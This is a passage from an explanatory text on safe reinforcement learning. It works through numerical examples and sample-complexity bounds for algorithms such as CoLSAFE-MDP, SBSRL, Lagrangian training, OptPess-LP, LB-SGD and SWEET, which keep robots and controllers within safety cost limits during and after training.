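In round 1 the rover measures 18 degrees at A1, so the neighbouring slopes can be at most 28, and the algorithm certifies A2 and B1. In round 2 the rover visits both. It measures 24 degrees at A2, so the neighbouring slopes could be as steep as 34, and the algorithm can't certify any cells from that measurement. The 19 degrees it measures at B1 is low enough to certify B2 and C1. In round 3 the rover measures 26 degrees at B2, which is too steep to certify any more cells, and 20 at C1, which is just low enough to certify C2 and D1. The certified region has grown from one cell to three, then five, then seven.

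The certified set now stops growing, because C2 and D1 measure 25 and 21 degrees, both over 20. But the rover can return to D1 and take three more readings. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so four readings cut it from 2 degrees to 1, and D2 can be certified because 21 + 1 + 8 = 30. Those three extra samples add only one cell. No number of samples can certify A3 or D3, although both are safe. Each borders a certified cell of 24 degrees, and 24 + 8 is over the limit even with perfect measurements. The finished data set covers eight of the ten safe cells and lacks two that lie beside the dangerous ones, so the rover can never reach a goal at D3.

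The guarantee depends on the smoothness constant. If the designers had set it to 3 degrees per cell, the reading of 25 degrees at C2 would have been enough to certify C3, since 25 + 2 + 3 = 30, and the rover would have driven onto a 31-degree slope.

Travel costs samples too. In rounds 2 and 3 the rover needed six moves to take four new readings, because it had to go back through A1 and B1. This is why the bound that Murali and colleagues prove on the exploration phase has three factors:

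$$\text{exploration steps}\;\le\; D\cdot|S|\cdot N .$$

|S| is the number of cells, N is the number of readings that brings the error at a cell below a chosen target, and D is the longest drive between two certified cells. In one experiment they used a 20-by-20 grid with L = 0.08 on an abstract safety scale. With their settings, an error target of 0.10 gives N = 97. If the rover can cross the whole grid, D is 38 and the bound is about 1.5 million steps. Lowering the target to 0.09 raises N to about 407. A target of 0.08 is out of reach at any price, because the algorithm averages readings over neighbouring cells, and that alone can introduce an error of 0.08. Murali and colleagues call the bound a worst case, since in practice each reading also informs the cells around it.

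CoLSAFE-MDP needs less computation than earlier algorithms of its type, but more samples. The earlier algorithms estimate danger with Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings. CoLSAFE-MDP uses a weighted average that it can update in constant time, so exploring the Mars terrain took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 for the older method. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm expands the safe region more cautiously and needs more iterations. That tradeoff may suit a rover with a weak processor, but on most machines saving a second of computing matters less than avoiding another drive.

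They also report nearly three times as many certified safe cells as the older method, 1,979 against 674. The 1,979 figure cannot be right as printed, because the terrain they describe has only 1,600 cells (40 by 40), and a sixth of those are unsafe.

A learner that only maximizes reward may never enlarge its safe region, because the cells or policies that would extend it may yield little reward. CoLSAFE-MDP therefore explores first and seeks reward afterwards. The algorithm of As and colleagues does the same with policies instead of cells. It first runs whichever safe policy is expected to pass through the most uncertain states, and it adds new policies if they are similar enough to one whose worst plausible cost is below the threshold by some margin.

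### Testing a policy on many possible machines

CoLSAFE-MDP assumes that the designers know where each action leads. They don't know this for a car on a slippery floor, where the danger of a policy depends on how the car will respond. The SBSRL algorithm, from *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), randomly samples several possible models of the machine and lets a policy run only if it is safe in all of them.

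The designers supply a rough model, a bound on its error, and the assurance that at least one policy keeps a margin κ below the threshold in every model within that bound. The algorithm draws M models at the outset. After each episode it adjusts any that have become implausible. It then considers only policies that satisfy

$$J_c(\pi,f_m)\le\tau-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M,\qquad \Delta=\eta\,\sqrt d\;\frac{H^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma}.$$

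J_c(π, f_m) is the expected total cost of policy π in model f_m. The true machine has d state variables, and η is the largest error the closest sampled model may make in predicting any of them. C_max is the highest possible cost of one step, and σ is the size of the random disturbances.

The safety proof requires a policy to have a cost of at most τ − Δ in all M sampled models. If M is large enough, at least one of these models is very likely to lie within η of the truth. The policy's cost in that model differs from its true cost by at most Δ, so its true cost is at most (τ − Δ) + Δ = τ. Because the policy has to pass in every model, there is no need to identify the close one.

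Δ must be smaller than the baseline margin κ. Otherwise even the baseline policy could fail the test, and the learner would have no policy to run. Since Δ grows with the square of the horizon, episodes twice as long need a model four times as close for the same κ, and so a larger M. Extra models take more computing time but no more samples. But the method is impractical if the baseline policy only just meets the threshold, because κ is then very small.

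Among the policies that pass and visit enough uncertain states to teach the learner something, SBSRL picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Collection stops when no permitted policy visits enough of these states. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens within a number of episodes proportional to γ³/ε², where γ measures how much the data could reveal about the machine. Halving ε therefore makes the bound at least four times as large.

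The resulting policy is near-optimal only among those the learner can reach from the baseline through small changes, where every policy along the way is safe by some margin. For example, if there is a safe route on each side of an obstacle and every policy in between hits it, a learner whose baseline passes on the left will collect no data about the route on the right. Nothing overrides the learner within an episode, so all the logged actions are its own. The limit applies only to the expected total cost.

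Vignola and colleagues used 30 sampled models in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, and saw no violations in the main runs. When they enforced the limit only on the average model, the learner broke it in both tasks. These results are good evidence for testing against a range of models, but weaker evidence for the theorem. The theorem can require far more than 30 models, and its proof does not cover the faster sampling method used in the main runs.

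Vignola and colleagues also tried the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a stack of tyres to a goal. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15 per episode that allowed light contact. They first collected 25,000 real transitions with a safe but mediocre policy, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps a second. The learner then trained for 75 episodes in each of three repetitions, using five neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. It earned more reward than the original policy and kept its average cost within the limit, while a version that relied on the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs. They say that their theorems do not carry over to the neural version.

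For further simulated benchmarks, they started with data from a policy they describe as potentially unsafe. The reported safety covers only what the learner did afterwards, not the collection of that initial data, which would have carried a real risk on hardware.

### Raising a penalty after violations

*Lagrangian training*, the method described earlier of subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, asks for none of this knowledge. After each batch of episodes the algorithm compares the measured average cost $\hat C$ with the threshold and updates

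$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\hat C-\tau)\},$$

where α is a step size that the designers choose. Nothing checks an action or a policy before it runs.

If the York vehicle gains one unit of reward for each step in an unsafe zone, it will keep driving through the zones until λ passes 1. Its limit is 20 such steps per episode. If it takes 60, with α = 0.01 and an update every 20 episodes, each update raises λ by 0.01 × (60 − 20) = 0.4, so λ passes 1 at the third update. By then the vehicle has run 60 episodes and spent 3,600 steps in the zones, three times the 1,200 that the limit allows. A larger α would shorten this phase, but it could also push λ so high that the vehicle avoids the zones by a wide margin and loses reward, until λ falls and the vehicle spends more time in the zones again.

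This method raises the penalty only in response to violations, so it cannot work without them. On the panel with two switches, it would have to press the fatal switch to learn to avoid it. Training can also end before the learner reaches the limit. In one navigation task that Goodall and Belardinelli used for comparison, a standard Lagrangian learner finished with an estimated safety probability of zero.

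However, Lagrangian training supplies much of the data that the cautious methods leave out. Its early episodes pass through the unsafe zones and close to the obstacle, and the log records the learner's own actions there and their consequences.

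## What it costs to guarantee that the learned policy never exceeds the limit

The results here concern the finished policy only. The learner may break the limit any number of times during training.

Theorists distinguish two guarantees about the learned policy's expected total cost. Both also require the policy to earn within ε of the best possible reward. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the expected cost may exceed the threshold τ by up to ε. Under *strict feasibility*, it may not exceed τ at all. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1, τ is 20 and ε is 2. A policy with an expected cost of 21 then satisfies the relaxed cost limit but not the strict one. Guaranteeing strict feasibility can require a hundred times as much data.

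### The two bounds

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study a learner that gathers its data online, by running episodes from a starting state. The task has S states, A actions and H steps, with each step's reward and cost between 0 and 1. The learner knows the rewards and costs but not where its actions lead. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm finds a suitable policy after about

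$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ episodes (relaxed)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ episodes (strict)}.$$

The *slack* ζ is the threshold minus the expected cost of the safest possible policy. If the threshold is 20 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 10 per episode, the slack is 10. Each episode contains H samples, so the number of samples is H times the number of episodes.

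The relaxed bound does not depend on the slack, and it equals the known minimum for learning without a constraint. This is because the learner predicts reward and cost from the same samples, and predicting the cost to within about ε takes no more data than predicting the reward that closely. Earlier work had left open whether this minimum could be reached. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) proved a relaxed bound that grows with S² instead of S, which for a thousand states means a thousand times as much data.

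The algorithm counts which states each action has led to, and refits its model whenever the number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled. Before each episode it plans inside the model, adjusting a weight λ on cost much as Lagrangian training does. It adds a bonus to the predicted reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts a bonus from their predicted cost so that it will try them, which makes it underestimate cost while it learns. For strict feasibility, it compensates by planning against a threshold below τ, which is why the strict guarantee requires more samples.

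### Where the extra factor comes from

As in SBSRL, a learner that can predict a policy's expected cost only to within Δ must plan with a stricter limit of τ − Δ to guarantee that the true expected cost stays within τ.

The lower threshold may rule out the best policy. To see how much reward this can lose, imagine tossing a biased coin before each episode, and running the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best policy otherwise. The best policy costs at most τ and the safest costs τ − ζ, so the mixture costs at most

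$$\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\Big)\tau+\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\,(\tau-\zeta)=\tau-\Delta ,$$

which meets the lower threshold. The mixture loses reward only in the episodes that go to the safest policy, and no episode can lose more than H. The average loss is therefore at most HΔ/ζ. The learner never has to run this mixture or know the safest policy. The mixture only proves that at least one policy under the lower threshold is this good.

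The total loss of reward must stay within ε. Liu and colleagues allot half of that to the lower threshold, which gives

$$\Delta=\frac{\varepsilon\zeta}{2H},$$

and leave the other half for the remaining errors.

With 100 steps, a slack of 10 and ε = 2, Δ is 0.1, whereas relaxed feasibility allows an error of about 1, half of ε, in the predicted cost. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. In general, the precision has to rise by a factor of H/ζ and the data by (H/ζ)², which increases SAH³/ε² to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

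| Slack ζ, with H = 100 | Δ, with ε = 2 | Data compared with relaxed feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 times |
| 5 | 0.05 | 400 times |

This comparison depends only on the slack as a fraction of H. A slack of 50 in a 500-step episode increases the data needed by the same factor as a slack of 10 in a 100-step episode.

These multiples compare two worst-case bounds that omit constants and logarithms, which may differ between the two. The gap on a particular task may be much smaller. The omitted factors can also be large. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues give theirs in full as 256 times a logarithm, which multiplies the bare formula by about 4,000 for 20 states, 4 actions, 100 steps, one constraint and 95 per cent confidence. Engineers can therefore use the formulas to compare thresholds, but not to decide how many weeks of test-track time to book.

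Raising the confidence level increases the sample bound comparatively little, because the permitted probability of failure appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence multiplies the bound by at most 2.3.

### Why no algorithm can avoid it

An upper bound, such as the two above, gives an amount of data that is enough for one particular algorithm. A *lower bound* gives an amount that every algorithm needs on the hardest tasks of a given size. An upper and a lower bound *match* if they agree up to constants and logarithmic factors, in which case a better algorithm can improve on the upper bound only by those factors.

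Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved a lower bound for strict feasibility. Their learner has a *generative model*, a simulator that it can set to any state. It names an action and receives a random sample of the next state. An online learner has a harder job, because it must first reach a state before it can try anything there. The tasks that Vaswani and colleagues study have no fixed end, but each step counts for slightly less than the one before, by a discount factor γ. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then plays the part of the horizon, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. In the worst case, any algorithm that keeps the strict promise needs on the order of

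$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

queries to the simulator. Vaswani and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs no more than this, up to logarithms.

A choice between two routes shows why the slack matters for every algorithm. Suppose the average safety cost must not exceed 20 per episode. A slow route costs 10 and earns no reward, while a fast route earns 100 and costs either 20 or 20.3. If the fast route costs 20, the learner has to take it in at least 98 per cent of episodes to stay within ε = 2 of the best reward. If it costs 20.3, the learner has to take the slow route in at least 2.9 per cent of episodes to bring the average down to 20. No policy meets both requirements, so the learner has to find out which cost is the true one.

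If the learned policy must never exceed the limit, the smallest difference in cost that matters is about 0.2. Suppose the cost of the fast route varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10. Telling an average of 20 from 20.2, with a 5 per cent chance of each kind of mistake, then takes about 27,000 runs. Under relaxed feasibility the average may rise to 22, so only a difference of about 2.2 or more matters, and about 220 runs are enough. The ratio of the two run counts, roughly 120, is close to the 100 that (H/ζ)² gives for a slack of 10.

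Vaswani and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. A small error in the estimated cost can make the best policy appear to exceed the limit, and the reward lost by rejecting that policy is then much larger than the error.

Liu and colleagues argue that the lower bound also applies online. A simulator can play out whole episodes, so it can be used to run any online algorithm. An online algorithm that needed less data than the lower bound would therefore break the bound for simulators too. Vaswani and colleagues count single queries, while Liu and colleagues count episodes of H steps. Liu and colleagues state the converted bound in a single line, but the online model would make up the difference because an action's effect may change from one step of the episode to the next, which gives the learner H times as many effects to estimate. The bound depends on slack in the same way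 in both settings, so a simulator that can start anywhere does not remove the need for extra data when the threshold is tight.

### What the promise covers

These algorithms return a random mixture of policies. The learner of Liu and colleagues keeps the policy from every training episode and, in use, picks one at random before each new episode. The guarantee covers the average over that pick, so some stored policies may exceed τ if others stay far enough below it. An engineer who uses a single stored policy, perhaps because it is easier to test, loses the guarantee.

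This matters more for machines that never restart. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study tasks that run indefinitely, where the limit applies to the average cost per step. One example is a wireless sensor network with a cap on average power. With a simulator, and under an assumption about how much the outcomes vary, their algorithm needs about

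$$\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ (relaxed)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{SA(B+W)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ (strict)}$$

samples. B is the longest that the machine takes, on average, to settle into the states it will keep revisiting. W measures how much a good starting state can add to total reward or cost compared with a bad one. Slack is now a cost per step, between 0 and 1. A slack of 0.1 per step multiplies the data by 100, just as a slack of 10 does over 100 steps.

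Wei and colleagues also prove lower bounds that contain 1/ζ², so strict feasibility requires extra samples even without a fixed horizon. The lower bound with W holds for any algorithm, but the one with B holds only for algorithms that query every state–action pair equally often.

Their guarantee again covers a mixture of policies, but here the machine picks one policy at the start and follows it forever, even if that policy exceeds the limit. The guarantee holds on average over a large fleet, so an engineer responsible for one power plant can't rely on it to keep that plant within the limit.

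### Several limits at once

The York vehicle had three requirements, and most real machines have more. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the analysis of Vaswani and colleagues to m constraints. The bound grows by a factor of m under relaxed feasibility and m³ under strict feasibility, so three constraints would take 3 or 27 times as much data as one with the same slack.

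Buckley and colleagues have no matching lower bound, and they suspect that the m³ factor is higher than necessary. It arises because their proof has to cover every combination of weights λ, one per constraint, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with m. They compare their bound with an earlier strict bound by Bai and colleagues, which grows only in proportion to m but has an extra factor of the horizon. With a horizon of 100, the earlier bound is lower once there are more than ten constraints. Under relaxed feasibility, extra constraints may add very little to the number of samples needed. The bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so in the example with 20 states, going from one constraint to a hundred raises it by about 23 per cent.

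The effect of extra constraints on the slack may matter more than their number. Buckley and colleagues require a single policy to satisfy every constraint, and they define the slack as the smallest of its margins. Suppose one route keeps a vehicle 10 units below its radiation limit and another keeps it 10 units below its vibration limit, but no route stays more than 2 units below both. The slack is at least 10 for either limit alone but 2 for both together. With H = 100, reducing the slack ζ from 10 to 2 raises (H/ζ)² from 100 to 2,500, before any factor for the number of constraints.

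### Limits on rare events

For chance constraints, which limit the share δ of episodes that go over a set cost, Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithms. With a simulator, a learner needs about

$$SA\left[\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right]$$

queries. Here ρ is a safety margin in probability. If 5 per cent of episodes may go over the limit and ρ is one percentage point, the learner has to earn nearly as much as the best policy that goes over in at most 4 per cent. Its own policy must still meet the 5 per cent limit exactly.

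The algorithm tracks how much of the permitted cost an episode has left. It works backwards from the end of the episode to compute the highest probability of exceeding the permitted cost that is consistent with the data. It accepts only policies for which this probability is within the limit, and reports the problem as unresolved if it finds none. It checks every policy against the same set of samples, so the learner doesn't have to run separate trials for each.

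The term with ρ is the number of samples that the safety guarantee adds. It does not contain ε, so designers cannot reduce it by accepting somewhat less reward. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, the reward term is 4 million queries per state–action pair, ignoring constants. The safety term is 1 million if ρ is 0.01 and 100 million if ρ is 0.001.

This bound adds the samples needed for reward to those needed for safety, whereas the strict bound for expected cost multiplies ε² by ζ². That does not mean chance constraints need fewer samples, and Lu and Yi warn that the safety terms are not directly comparable. The strict bound measures the learner against the best policy that meets the limit, even one that only just meets it. Lu and Yi measure their learner against policies that keep a margin, so reward lost by requiring the margin does not count. They also allow only deterministic policies, and they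 assume that each action has few possible outcomes and that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may take an enormous amount of computation.

The margin ρ cannot exceed δ, so a limit on very rare events forces a small margin. The York collision requirement could mean one collision in ten missions or about one in 950. Even with the largest possible margin in each case, the safety term is about 9,000 times as large under the stricter reading. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the lower bound is a worst case over all values of δ, and the hardest tasks may not be those with a small δ.

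Replacing a chance constraint with a limit on average cost can also require more data. Lu and Yi simulated a battery on a power network with 14 nodes, where at most 15 per cent of runs could overload the lines by more than a set amount. With 1,500 samples for each state–action pair, their algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. They gave another learner a limit on average cost low enough to guarantee the same 15 per cent. It returned no policy in any test with up to 10,000 samples per pair, because the data did not yet show that at least one policy met the lower limit. With 20,000 samples per pair, it returned policies that earned about 0.2 per cent less reward than the best policy under the chance constraint.

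### Choosing a threshold

Costs cannot be negative, so the slack can never exceed the threshold itself. A threshold of 20 in a 100-step episode therefore means a factor of at least (100/20)² = 25, however safe the safest policy is. The York vehicle may spend 20 steps in unsafe zones during a mission of up to 250 steps, which would give a factor of at least 156. (The vehicle's range readings vary continuously, so the formulas for a finite number of states do not strictly apply to it.)

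Designers who want strict feasibility should estimate the slack ζ before they fix the threshold. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of two with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) queries. If the slack is larger than ε, this is fewer queries than the relaxed problem requires, ignoring constants. A baseline policy gives a lower bound more quickly, because the safest possible policy is at least as safe as the baseline, so the slack is at least the baseline margin κ. Buckley and colleagues point out that any lower bound on the slack is enough, though a loose one makes the algorithm collect more data than it needs.

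If the slack is small, raising the threshold slightly can save many samples. When the safest policy has a cost of 15, raising the threshold from 20 to 25 doubles the slack from 5 to 10 and cuts the bound on samples to a quarter. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the threshold came from. The York team, for instance, would need a new hazard study to justify 25. Designers can also make the safest policy safer, for example by never starting the vehicle inside an unsafe zone, which adds slack without permitting more harm.

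Another option is to give up some reward instead of collecting more data. A learner that works under relaxed feasibility with a threshold of τ − ε may exceed that threshold by ε and still stay within τ, so its final policy is strictly safe with only the samples that relaxed feasibility requires. However, it optimizes reward under the lower threshold, where the best available reward may be smaller. With H = 100, a slack of ζ = 10 and ε = 2, it could lose up to 20 units of reward from the lower threshold and another 2 from its own errors. The factor of (H/ζ)² in the sample count therefore comes from requiring a policy to be both strictly safe and nearly optimal, and strict safety alone can take far fewer samples.

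A loss of 20 is the worst case, and Lagrangian training gives a rough estimate of the actual loss. Once training has settled, the weight λ is roughly the reward lost per unit the threshold is lowered, near its current value. If λ is 0.5, lowering the threshold by 2 loses about 1 unit of reward, unless the loss per unit grows as the threshold falls. Few teams would collect a hundred times the data to avoid that. If λ is 8, the same change loses about 16 units, and the extra data may be worth collecting.

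## What it costs to stay safe while collecting the data

Suppose a team allows at most 0.10 expected crashes per episode during data collection. Its baseline policy averages 0.02 crashes per episode, and a policy that explores usefully averages 0.50. Before each episode the team picks one of the two at random, choosing the exploring policy with probability p. The average stays within the limit as long as

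$$p\;\le\;\frac{0.10-0.02}{0.50-0.02}=\frac16 .$$

At most one episode in six may explore. If the learner needs 100 exploring episodes and learns nothing from the baseline, the team has to run at least 600 episodes.

The numerator is the baseline margin κ, here 0.08. If the baseline averages 0.09 crashes, the share falls to 0.01/0.41, or one episode in 41. Under a limit of zero crashes, the exploring policy cannot run at all, because no number of safe episodes can offset one that might end in a crash.

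The limit controls the rate of crashes, not their number. The 600 episodes produce 60 crashes on average, 50 from the 100 exploring episodes and 10 from the 500 baseline episodes. Running only the exploring episodes would produce 50. The team that respects the limit therefore has more crashes for the same amount of exploration, and benefits only if the baseline episodes do useful work.

This mixture is naive because its exploring policy is fixed. A learner that uses its data can look for policies that explore with less risk, and run them more often as it becomes more certain of how risky they are.

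### Zero violation with a known baseline

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner can collect data while keeping, with high probability, the expected total cost of every policy it runs at or below the limit τ. The learner starts without knowing the rewards, the costs or where its actions lead, but it has a baseline policy and knows that policy's expected cost.

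Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, refits its estimates after every episode. Like the algorithm behind the online bounds for the final policy, it adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions. That algorithm also subtracts a bonus from their estimated cost, but OptPess-LP adds a margin instead, so it overestimates cost until it has enough data. The bonus and the margin both shrink as one over the square root of the number of visits. At first the margins are so large that even the baseline may appear to break the limit, so the algorithm runs the baseline. Once the baseline's estimated cost plus margin falls below the midpoint between its true cost and τ (0.06 in the crash example), the algorithm considers every policy whose estimated cost plus margin is at most τ and runs the one with the highest estimated reward.

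Liu and colleagues measure the price as *regret*, the total reward that the learner gives up over K episodes by not running the best safe policy from the start. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

$$\frac{H^3}{\kappa}\sqrt{S^3AK}\;+\;\frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{\kappa,\kappa^2\}} .$$

Comparable algorithms that are allowed to break the limit while learning have a regret of about H²√(S³AK), so for large K, safety multiplies the regret by H/κ. A safe learner therefore needs (H/κ)² times as many episodes to bring its average loss per episode down to ε. With 100 steps and a baseline margin of 10, it needs 100 times as many. The factor for a final policy that never exceeds the limit is similar, (H/ζ)², but depends on the slack ζ instead of the baseline margin κ. Since κ is at most ζ, a mediocre baseline makes the factor for safe learning the larger of the two.

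The guarantee is much weaker if the designers have no known baseline and know only that some policy with a given margin exists. In that case, a second algorithm keeps the total excess cost below a constant that does not grow with K. For 20 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and a margin of 10, the leading term of that constant is about three trillion units of cost, ignoring logarithmic factors. An episode can exceed its limit by at most 100 units, so a real machine could break the limit in every episode of its working life and still satisfy the guarantee. Because the guarantee applies to the total, cautious episodes can also offset dangerous ones.

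### What the margin pays for

In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) extended the zero-violation guarantee to tasks with too many states to count. They assume that rewards, costs and the effects of actions are all weighted sums of d known features, so the bound depends on d, not the number of states. They also assume that the learner knows the rewards and costs and has a baseline policy that meets the safety limit by a known margin.

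Their analysis also explains how the one-in-six share changes as data accumulate. Suppose the learner knows the baseline's cost exactly, while the best policy's cost may look as much as u above the limit because of poor data. A mixture then passes the safety test if the best policy's share is at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+u}.$$

The exploring policy in the crash example exceeds the limit by 0.40, and 0.08/(0.08 + 0.40) is again one in six. But u measures what the learner does not yet know, so it shrinks as the learner collects data. The share, 0.08/(0.08 + u), rises to a half at u = 0.08 and to ten in eleven at u = 0.008. As in the proof of the strict bound, the learner never has to run this mixture.

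Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret has three parts:

$$H^2\sqrt{d^3K}\;+\;\frac{d^3H^4}{\kappa^2}\;+\;\frac{H^4}{\kappa}\sqrt{d^5K}.$$

The first part is the regret of a standard unconstrained learner. The term with κ² covers the episodes in which the learner runs the baseline because it is not yet confident enough to run anything else. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of these episodes, but the number grows only logarithmically with K. The last part is the reward lost to caution after those episodes.

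Kitamura and colleagues argue that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on 1/κ² in the middle term, citing a lower bound for one-step problems. They could not determine whether the factor 1/κ in the last term is also necessary, though every earlier safe method they list has it. The last term matters more for a team that wants high precision, because halving ε doubles the number of episodes the middle term requires and quadruples the number the last term requires.

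The method handles only one constraint. The learner finds the right weight on safety by repeatedly halving an interval, which works because a higher weight always makes the policy safer when the estimates are exact. With several constraints there are several weights, and raising one of them may make the policy less safe in another respect.

### Slowing down near the limit

The methods above rely on a model of where actions lead. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, analyse LB-SGD, which adjusts the policy directly from the results of episodes. It starts from a safe policy and maximises

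$$(\text{expected reward})+\eta\,\log m ,$$

where m is the policy's own margin, the distance between its expected cost and the limit. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as m approaches zero, which is why such a term is called a *log barrier*. The weight on safety is η/m. With η = 0.1, it is 0.1 at a margin of 1 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. Lagrangian training raises the weight after violations, whereas the barrier raises it before they happen. LB-SGD also limits the size of each update so that the new policy cannot land beyond the limit.

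The learner must estimate m, the policy's distance from the limit, from samples, and an error matters more when m is small. The number of episodes needed for an equally accurate update grows with 1/m⁴, so halving the distance requires sixteen times as many episodes. To get within ε of the best reward, η has to shrink in proportion to ε, and m may fall to the order of ε. Each update then takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes, and training takes on the order of 1/ε² updates, for a total of about 1/ε⁶ episodes.

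Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with C-NPG-PDA, which needs about 1/ε⁴ samples but whose policies satisfy the limit only on average over all of training. They call the difference "the price for ensuring safe exploration". The two totals differ by a factor of ε⁻² (100 at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01), not by the additional ε⁻² samples mentioned in their abstract. Unlike the factor for OptPess-LP, this one grows as the team asks for more precision.

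This comparison is weak evidence about safety itself. Ni and Kamgarpour also list RPG-PD, which requires a simulator and guarantees the safety of only the last policy, with a bound of 1/ε¹⁴. Since this weaker guarantee comes with a far larger bound, the exponents depend heavily on how each algorithm works and how its inventors analysed it. In a grid-world experiment, LB-SGD stayed safe and found the best policy with fewer samples than RPG-PD. The full bound also contains a factor of (1 − γ)⁻¹² for each constraint, or 10²⁴ at γ = 0.99, which makes it too large to predict how many samples are needed in practice. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the extra samples near the limit are inherent in safe exploration or come from their algorithm and its analysis.

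### SWEET: safe exploration at "nearly no" extra cost

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) seems to contradict all of this. In *reward-free* learning, the learner first explores without any reward. Someone then names a reward, and the learner must produce a good policy for it without collecting more data, so it needs a model accurate enough for any reward. Huang and colleagues add a cost limit to the exploration phase and allow a different limit on the final policy.

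They scale rewards and costs so that the total in one episode never exceeds 1. The crash example fits this scale if a crash ends the episode. Their algorithm, SWEET, uses a number U(π) for each policy π, which bounds how far the model's prediction of any total under π can be from the truth. U is small for policies that keep to well-visited states and large for policies that leave them. In the version for a finite number of states, SWEET works as follows:

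1. Run the baseline, record the episode and refit the model.
2. If the baseline's predicted cost plus its U is τ − κ/2 or more, keep running the baseline.
3. Otherwise certify every policy whose predicted cost plus U is at most τ.
4. Run the certified policy with the largest U, refit the model and check again.
5. Stop when the baseline passes the test in step 2 and no certified policy has a U above a target T.

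In the crash example, the learner runs only the baseline until the baseline's predicted crash rate plus U drops below 0.06. After that, it may run a policy with a predicted rate of 0.05 and a U of 0.03, which total 0.08, but not one with the same predicted rate and a U of 0.07, which total 0.12. It always picks the permitted policy whose predictions are least certain, so each episode collects data where the model is worst.

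When SWEET stops, it has directly checked only the certified policies. The later reward may require a policy outside that set, so the theorem must show that the model is accurate for that policy too. The proof takes the most uncertain policy, however dangerous, and blends it with the baseline as in the one-in-six example. A single policy that randomises at each step can take each action in each state as often as the blend does, so the blend counts as a policy that SWEET could certify.

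The certified blend is reached by raising the dangerous policy's share until the blend's predicted cost plus U equals τ. That sum started at least κ/2 below τ and can rise by at most 2 as the share goes from zero to one, so the certified blend has covered at least a fraction κ/4 of the total rise. Predicted cost rises linearly with the share, while Huang and colleagues construct U to rise fastest at the beginning, so U has completed at least the same fraction of its own rise. Since the certified blend has a U of at most T, the dangerous policy's own U is at most 4T/κ, or 50T for κ = 0.08.

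The learner can model a dangerous policy well without running it in every episode, because a blend of policies that runs it in one episode out of six still visits the same states, though less often.

### Where the margins enter

The full theorem refines this argument and bounds the number of exploration episodes, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$HSA\Big(S+\log\tfrac1\delta\Big)\left[\frac{1}{\zeta^2u^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right],\qquad u=\min\Big\{\frac{\varepsilon}{2},\frac{\Delta_{\min}}{2},\frac{\varepsilon\Delta_{\min}}{5},\frac{\tau}{4},\frac{\kappa}{16}\Big\}.$$

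Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, u is the accuracy the model must reach for every policy, and ζ is the slack of the limit that applies during exploration. Δ_min is the smallest slack among the limits on exploration and on the final policy.

The baseline margin κ appears by itself in the last term of the bracket, which does not depend on ε. It also appears in u, where it matters only if the team asks for so little precision that ε is large compared with κ. Δ_min enters through the product εΔ_min, and only if the final policy has its own limit. The slack ζ always multiplies the main term.

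For example, let ε be 0.01 and let the baseline be the safest possible policy, so that κ, ζ and Δ_min are all 0.08. Ignoring constants, the bracket gives:

| What has to be safe | Size of the bracket | Compared with no limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/ε² | 1 |
| Exploration only | (1/ζ²)(1/ε² + 1/κ²) | about 160 |
| Exploration and the final policy | (1/ζ²)(1/(ε²Δ_min²) + 1/κ²) | about 24,000 |

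(The two lower rows follow a simplified form that Huang and colleagues give, which also multiplies the κ term by 1/ζ².)

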